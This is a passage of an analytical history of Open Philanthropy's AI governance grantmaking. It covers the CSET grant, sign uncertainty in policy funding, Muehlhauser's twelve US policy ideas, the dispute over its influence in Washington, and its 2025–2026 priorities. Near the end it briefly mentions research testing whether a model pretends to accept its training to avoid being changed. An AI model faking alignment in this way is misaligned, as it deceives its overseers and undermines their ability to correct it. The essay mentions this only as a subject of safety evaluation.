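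### CSET and the change in scale

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes a think tank that would give policymakers nonpartisan technical advice on new technologies and security, beginning with AI. The center planned to assess technological developments around the world, brief officials on practical options and train people for policy jobs.

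The $55 million grant covered five years, so CSET alone would receive $11 million a year, about as much as Open Philanthropy had given to all its AI work in 2016. The grant was 36 times the size of the UCLA gift. Georgetown University's *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown* describes CSET as the largest centre for AI and policy in the United States.

Open Philanthropy expected governments to come under growing pressure to act if AI kept improving quickly. It could not foresee which decisions would matter, so it wanted officials to have good advisers before they had to decide.

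Open Philanthropy also worried about how national security officials thought. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had argued in his report *Technology Roulette* that having better technology than an enemy does not by itself make a country secure. It prevents neither accidents nor what he called emergent effects, which appear in a system as a whole but in none of its individual parts. His example was the First World War, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe later used too. Open Philanthropy agreed, and gave arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes as possible emergent effects of AI. A government that pursued only superiority could make both accidents and emergent effects much more likely.

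CSET also offered a way around Dewey's problem of finding a discipline that produced AI strategists, because its founding director, Jason Matheny, could recruit them from government. Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He knew a lot about AI and shared Open Philanthropy's interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. His first team included a former China analyst from the CIA and a former Pentagon official who had worked on arms control.

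This made the grant depend heavily on Matheny. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left and later became head of RAND, but Open Philanthropy went on to increase its support. CSET later put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million, with Open Philanthropy as the main source. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, which presumably made it less dependent on its founder.

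The staff also worried that advice on such a speculative subject might come too early to be useful, and that attention from CSET might lead to premature regulation. They did not list the risk that CSET would itself encourage a race. A think tank that tells American officials how far China has got may calm them if they have exaggerated the threat, but it may also strengthen the concern with superiority that Danzig criticised. The effect depends largely on what the analysts find, which no funder can determine in advance.

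### Did the 2016 case start the field?

Open Philanthropy's later documents refer back to its 2016 case for funding work on advanced AI. In 2020 Muehlhauser used Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI and referred readers to the 2016 post on the philanthropic opportunity for the reasons behind the programme. The grant pages for OpenAI and CSET both mention the 2016 case and repeat its two main kinds of risk.

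The reference on the CSET page is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes in a paragraph almost identical to one published for OpenAI two years earlier, so the staff were probably reusing a standard introduction. The argument made specifically for CSET is about accidents and emergent effects. It draws more on Danzig than on Karnofsky's two classes, and it treats as a serious risk the kind of war that neither class covered. The same is true of the Stanford grant. According to Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition*, it paid for planning research on accidents in the context of competition, which Karnofsky had barely discussed.

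Toner's career is better evidence. She advised policymakers and other funders on AI policy for Open Philanthropy, investigated the UCLA grant and co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious use. She then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing as an affiliate of Dafoe's centre, and became CSET's director of strategy and plans. She brought experience from Open Philanthropy to two of the institutions it funded. But people also moved the other way, as Dewey had after the Future of Life Institute's competition.

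That competition is the main rival explanation. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* records that the 2015 call invited applications to found centres for policy and forecasting, as well as ordinary research projects. The call came more than a year before Karnofsky's post. Open Philanthropy decided to contribute only late in the process and believed the competition would have gone ahead anyway. Its staff had also taken most of the policy questions in their 2015 cause report from the call, so some of the influence ran from the competition to Open Philanthropy.

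The Future of Life Institute also helped fund the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, a joint venture of researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. FHI hired Miles Brundage as the centre's policy research fellow in 2016. He helped organise its February 2017 workshop on "bad actors and AI", which led to the report on malicious use, the best-known early study of misuse. Open Philanthropy had not created the centre, although some of its money had gone into the 2015 competition.

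Other funders entered the field at about the same time. The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, paid for a new Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, and FHI won part of that grant in 2016. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, based mainly at MIT and Harvard. Its founders were more concerned with fairness, accountability and AI already in use than with transformative AI, so they did not need Karnofsky's argument. The fund was many times larger than everything Open Philanthropy had by then given specifically for AI policy.

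The claim that the 2016 case started the whole field of AI governance is too strong. It is more plausible for the part of the field concerned with catastrophe, but FHI and the Future of Life Institute were already working on that. The 2016 case does explain the order in which Open Philanthropy spent its money. Karnofsky had much clearer plans for technical work than for misuse, and technical researchers got most of the grants for the next two years.

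Open Philanthropy's own contribution is clearest in the size of the institutions it funded. Another donor might have paid for a few fellowships or another workshop at Oxford. It is much harder to think of one in 2019 that was worried about accidents and arms races from future AI and was ready to commit $55 million to CSET, a think tank that had not yet opened. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant did provide $2 million over two years for research on AI and cybersecurity in CSET's first year, but Hewlett was adding a programme to a centre that already existed.

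## How policy grants were chosen and how the view of regulation changed

Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million to advise officials rather than campaign for any particular law. Open Philanthropy's staff had thought since 2015 that it was too early to regulate AI, and they worried that their own grants might lead to bad rules. By 2023, the head of their AI governance work thought American companies should need a licence to develop the most powerful models.

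### Why regulation seemed premature

In the 2015 cause report, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that people understood the risks and the policy options too poorly for anyone to advocate regulation yet. They accepted that giving money to the field might lead to unnecessary rules, but guessed that it would more probably prevent them, for three reasons:

- If more people thought carefully about policy, governments would be more likely to regulate only where they needed to.
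- Governments might regulate AI eventually whatever funders did, and earlier study could make the rules better.
- Technical research was especially unlikely to lead to regulation. It might draw attention to dangers, but people would probably see less need for rules if computer scientists seemed to be paying attention to the problem.

The point about technical research looks the weakest, because scientists can reassure the public by working on a problem without solving it. It also fits poorly with events at Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser cited AI experts' fears as a reason to regulate in 2023.

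Karnofsky was more worried in 2016, mainly because people funded to discuss misuse would have a reason to seek attention. In his post on the philanthropic opportunity, he also warned that AI researchers who opposed regulation might become hostile to any discussion of risk. That would have harmed Open Philanthropy's technical programme, which depended on those researchers.

But Karnofsky also saw an argument for policy grants. He thought the risks had already received so much attention, some of it exaggerated, that governments might intervene too early even if Open Philanthropy stayed silent. Credible public analysis of whether and when to regulate would, he thought, probably lead to better decisions.

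Both arguments can be right if the funder chooses its grantees carefully. An analyst with five years of secure funding is free to conclude that nothing needs doing, while a campaign group that reaches the same conclusion may have to close. This may be one reason to prefer universities and think tanks to campaigners, though universities and think tanks also need to show a funder that their subject is important.

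### Goals that might do harm

Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who came to lead Open Philanthropy's AI governance work, began his 2020 account of that work with a success in nuclear security. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, many people feared that some of its more than 27,000 nuclear weapons would reach terrorists or hostile states. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the problem. Ash Carter, who helped write its main report, presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced legislation that provided hundreds of millions of dollars to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

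The foundations deserve only part of the credit. Carter and a co-author recalled, in a passage that Open Philanthropy quoted in a note, that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them.

Muehlhauser used the story only to show that governing a technology well can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, not to suggest that AI resembled loose warheads. In 1991 almost anyone could see that fewer unguarded warheads meant less danger. AI policy had few goals that clear, which made his job much harder.

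A funder that wants a good outcome from transformative AI has to choose intermediate goals, which are concrete achievements, such as a new law, that might make that outcome more likely. Muehlhauser often could not tell whether achieving such a goal would help. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might raise economic growth and make politics less hostile, or leave too little time for safety work.

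He called this sign uncertainty, meaning that he did not know whether the effect of reaching a goal would be positive or negative. He illustrated the cost with a $1 million grant that has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each expected unit costs $25,000.

Suppose the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, leaving a 40% chance of no effect. The expected value becomes 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, at $50,000 per unit. That is half the expected value without the risk of harm, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm. The table extends his example to other chances of harm.

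| Chance of benefit | Chance of harm | Expected units | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 40% | 10% | 30 | about $33,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | No expected benefit at any price |

Open Philanthropy funds only work that it expects to do more than a minimum amount of good per dollar. If the most it would pay for a unit of good were $40,000, it would accept the grant with a 10% chance of harm and reject the one with a 20% chance. But nobody can reliably tell those chances apart for grants like these. Hits-based giving works much better when failed grants achieve nothing than when they make things worse.

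The same arithmetic helps explain why Muehlhauser spent money on research. Suppose a study could reveal in advance whether the grant with a 20% chance of harm would actually do harm. The funder would then make the grant only 80% of the time, spending an average of $800,000 for an expected 40 units, or $20,000 per unit. Even if the study cost $200,000, the price would only return to $25,000 per unit. Real studies of AI policy are much less reliable than this, so they are worth less.

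Muehlhauser was more often unsure whether a project would do good or harm on balance when it involved governance than when it involved technical alignment work. But Open Philanthropy does not seem to have weighed possible harm consistently, since its published case for the OpenAI grant did not discuss the risk of intensifying a race to build advanced AI.

His caution led him to favour four kinds of work:

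- Research on how AI may develop and which intermediate goals would help, for example at GovAI.
- Research and advocacy for the few goals that already seemed good. One was better ways to gain high assurance, meaning strong grounds for confidence that an advanced AI system will behave as it should.
- Building the field, through scholarships, career advice and new institutions.
- Advice and training for governments and companies, for example from CSET and through the Wilson Center's seminars for congressional staff.

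Most of this work does not commit the funder to a particular law. But it can also be unclear whether advice and training do more good than harm, since a well-informed official may use the knowledge to speed up a race. Muehlhauser conceded that some of this doubt remained even about the work he admired most. In the same post, Open Philanthropy listed examples including studies of how rivals might cooperate, analyses of the computer chip supply chain, and writing on how to prevent accidents when countries compete.

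### Surveys of which goals would help

In 2020, Muehlhauser had no list of goals that he trusted, because his views were changing too quickly. Open Philanthropy later paid for a survey of other people's opinions. The think tank Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, how large they thought the risk was, and when transformative AI might arrive. It also asked for their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of such AI safely.

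Rethink Priorities used an example from global health to explain what an intermediate goal is. "Improve literacy rates in Sub-Saharan Africa" is more specific than "help the poor", but less specific than a decision about which school to build. AI governance needed goals at the same level of detail.

Rethink Priorities shared a summary of the results with people who asked for it and agreed to limits on passing it on. Such a survey can identify goals that many people favour and few consider harmful, which is useful to a funder who fears doing harm, but it can't show that those people are right. Rethink Priorities chose people it believed knew about longtermist AI governance, an approach that gives great moral weight to the distant future. They had probably read many of the same authors, so the survey was a good way to find out what the field thought but did little to guard against the echo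 chamber that worried Karnofsky in 2016.

GovAI gathered the views of a broader group of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported that they overwhelmingly supported several precautions, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

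The survey is better evidence of agreement because some respondents worked for the companies that would have to take the precautions. But the agreement is about good practice, and an executive can want outside audits for her own company and still oppose a law requiring them, perhaps because she expects officials to write it badly. The survey therefore did more to narrow the choice of safety measures than to resolve the doubt about regulation.

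### Twelve ideas for American policy

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Muehlhauser (2023) published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, the kind of list he had lacked in 2020. He still thought the United States generally regulated too much and that most people underrated the benefits of rapid innovation. But he wrote that about half of the AI experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and he thought this justified ambitious regulation. He did not say how large a chance counts as reasonable.

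His ideas mainly concern "frontier" models, the most capable ones, and the huge collections of chips that companies need to train them. They fall roughly into four groups:

| Purpose | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Keep dangerous models from spreading | Export controls on frontier models, strict security requirements, public money for research on defensive security |
| Let the government see what companies are building | Tracking of advanced chips with licences for large clusters, licences to develop frontier models, reports of certain AI incidents |
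| Make developers more careful | Safety tests with an independent auditor, clearer legal liability, public money for certain kinds of safety research, an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety |
| Stop a project in an emergency | Security features built into chips, ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly |

Some of these ideas address dangers Open Philanthropy had described in 2015 and 2016. Security requirements make misuse harder, tests may prevent accidents, and the antitrust exemption could help rivals agree not to cut corners on safety. The list does much less to prevent the abuse of power. A government that can shut down any large AI project could use that power against a company that displeased it, and none of the ideas addresses this danger.

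Muehlhauser warned that the opinions in the list were his own and not Open Philanthropy's, that any of the ideas might do more harm than good, that none was detailed enough to enact immediately, and that the post "shouldn't" convince anyone. He published it because many people were asking him for suggestions. In 2023 he was still unsure whether such policies would help or harm, but he had become willing to guess publicly.

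The policies he left out included subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. He had weakly favoured these a year earlier, but by April 2023 he weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they might bring dangerous AI sooner. He said that more analysis could change his mind again. If someone who studies these questions full time can reverse his view of a policy within a year, a funder has good reason to hesitate before paying others to campaign for it.

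He also did not prioritize laws that merely slow AI down, such as a copyright rule that would make training data harder to obtain. He thought it more important to be able to slow progress in a future period of great danger than to slow it in 2023. He considered global regulation necessary but had seen no proposal that was both feasible and effective. He guessed that the United States should act first and then persuade other countries, as it had with its October 2022 controls on chip exports.

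### Larger grants and more people in Washington

Open Philanthropy's support for governance research grew after 2020. After the May 2020 grant, it gave GovAI another $2,537,600 over two years to do research and train people who wanted to enter the field, according to Open Philanthropy's grant page. It also gave GovAI a separate $2.5 million for general support and recommended $1,167,513 for the Safe AI Forum's work on AI policy.

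RAND, which Matheny led by then, received more. The hostile blog post *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (Naked Capitalism, 2023) cites grants of $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity.

The most disputed recipient was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps people who understand new technologies get jobs in government and at think tanks. One of its founders, Remco Zwetsloot, had written about structural risk with Dafoe in 2019. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and that Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023.

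Horizon fits the 2020 method well. The funder doesn't have to know which AI bill Congress should pass if it can increase the number of people in Congress who understand the subject. But the grant is neutral only if the fellows are, because a programme can influence policy through its choice of fellows even if it never tells them what to think.

### The dispute over influence

Politico published the best-known criticism on 13 October 2023. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He wrote that the network wanted policymakers to make preventing an AI apocalypse their top priority, which could draw attention away from other concerns and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

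Fortune (2023) repeated the findings and called the influence covert. A week after the Politico article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded AI policy groups had recently opened in Washington and that most had links to effective altruism. Bordelon later wrote a series about the funder and its allies, which a LessWrong post lists under the title *Catalogue of Politico reports and other cited articles*.

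Open Philanthropy had influence, but it is harder to show that the influence was improper. Outside groups paid for experts in Congress long before AI became a political subject. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists there since 1973. Horizon was also open about its purpose, telling The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it wanted to bring together the worlds of policy and new technology. But an association with members in every science has no single view of AI, whereas much of the money for the new AI groups came from one couple with known priorities. An official who hears the same concern from a fellow, a think tank and a university centre may think she has three independent opinions when one funder supports all three.

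The critics were right that Open Philanthropy cared less about immediate harms. Karnofsky had ranked job loss and inequality below misuse and accidents in 2016. This did not necessarily divert Congress from other rules, because Congress could have regulated both present and future harms, or neither. A dozen or so fellows are also a small group among thousands of congressional staff, though a few people who understand a technical bill can have influence far out of proportion to their number.

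Whether leading companies benefit depends on the policy. Licences and audits have fixed costs, which a company with billions in revenue can pay more easily than a new competitor. An antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety would also suit the largest developers. But Muehlhauser suggested that export controls might apply only to models trained with more computing power than $1 billion could buy in 2023, which would spare almost every small company. Independent tests and liability for harm would mostly burden the leaders.

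The personal ties made suspicion reasonable. Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board when he published his twelve ideas. He disclosed this in a note and said he had no shares and received no pay. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president. These ties don't show that either man wanted to help the company at the public's expense, but someone can favour an organisation because he trusts the people in it, even with no money at stake.

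Open Philanthropy leaders Berger and Oehlsen replied to some of these criticisms in 2025 in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They wrote that they supported experts who disagreed with them and with one another. They cited two papers from groups they had funded, one of them RAND, that gave opposing evidence on whether language models make a biological attack more likely. Open Philanthropy had also given the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk.

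These examples are good evidence against the charge that grantees have to reach a particular conclusion, but weaker evidence against a bias in the choice of subject, because both papers were about a risk that Open Philanthropy already considered important.

Muehlhauser answered other criticisms in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a series of forum posts under his username. He shared examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies, though a reader found that the list wrongly included journalists the funder had never supported. He also wrote that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". The progress he had in mind was the network of government AI safety institutes, company safety policies and, arguably, controls on chip exports.

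That remark describes how officials and experts ordinarily write technical rules, though a critic of the Washington network could quote it as a confession. Quiet work becomes a problem when the public can't find out who pays for it. Open Philanthropy published many of its grants, but a citizen who met a fellow in a senator's office might not have known to check them.

Readers of the same posts complained that Good Ventures avoided right-of-centre policy work. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of this work. He said other donors had millions of dollars available but there were too few promising projects, which another participant doubted. Muehlhauser added that Good Ventures did pay for Horizon's fellows, who regularly worked with Republicans.

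Berger and Oehlsen considered it crucial to keep support for AI safety bipartisan. They wrote in 2025 that AI's growing economic importance had produced "a new and well-financed opposition to many AI safety efforts", which made bipartisan support harder to keep. The fear of influence now applied to both sides, since companies that opposed new rules could also pay for lobbyists and experts.

### Priorities in 2025 and 2026

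In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for governance grants in six areas: technical AI governance, policy development, the policies of frontier companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis and threat modelling. By then it had made more than 320 grants on risks from advanced AI, worth over $450 million in total, or about $1.4 million on average.

Open Philanthropy had changed its name to Coefficient Giving by the time the call for proposals closed on 25 January 2026. In the *Request for Proposals*, staff said they expected their giving for AI governance to keep growing that year. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* reports more than 570 grants, although the fund may include programmes that the earlier total left out.

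Berger and Oehlsen sorted the work into three parts. Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do, for instance by testing whether a model pretends to accept its training to avoid being changed. Safeguards include technical protections, company policies and laws. Capacity means trained people and strong institutions, much as in the 2020 list.

Their view of regulation lay between the caution of 2015 and the urgency of Muehlhauser's list. They thought governments could and should already be using many policies to reduce catastrophic risks. But they wanted rules proportionate to the danger, often found rules against smaller harms too restrictive, and were typically sceptical of regulation that did little about the worst cases. The work they valued included proposals to make large developers adopt certain safety practices, such as California's SB 53 and a bipartisan bill in Congress,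 the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act.

They also valued "if-then" policies, in which a company promises to take a certain precaution if its AI reaches a certain level of danger. This partly avoids the problem of not knowing whether a policy will do more good than harm. If the dangerous ability never appears, the rule imposes little burden, and if it does appear, the case for acting is much stronger than before. The difficult part is deciding which test result should trigger the precaution, and Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $358,850 to define and forecast such tripwires. The promises are also hard to enforce. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026.

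Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term while governments build up their abilities. They reject the assumption that safer AI always means slower progress. Their advice is close to Open Philanthropy's in 2015, except that Open Philanthropy wanted outside experts to prepare, and Winter and Bullock want the state to prepare as well. Both plans depend on having enough time between the first clear warning and the catastrophe, and a sudden breakthrough might not leave enough.

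By 2025, Open Philanthropy's view of misuse had become more specific. Karnofsky had not mentioned a particular technology, but Berger and Oehlsen named biological weapons deadlier than natural diseases, and governments that use surveillance and personalised propaganda to stay in power. They listed loss of control as a separate danger. They also described military and information systems changing so fast that a crisis could escalate by accident, a danger close to the one Amodei had raised in 2015.

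Their account of power is narrower, covering authoritarian regimes that use AI to keep control but not the head of an AI company or an elected leader who uses it to seize power in a democracy. Such seizures of power are the main subject of the report on AI-enabled coups.

Berger and Oehlsen thought it very important for democracies to keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. That goal is hard to combine with slowing a race, and they observed that companies racing to build more powerful models often invest far less in safety measures. Export controls can preserve a lead without speeding up American AI, which subsidies might do, but the models by Stafford and colleagues suggest that holding back a trailing rival can backfire.
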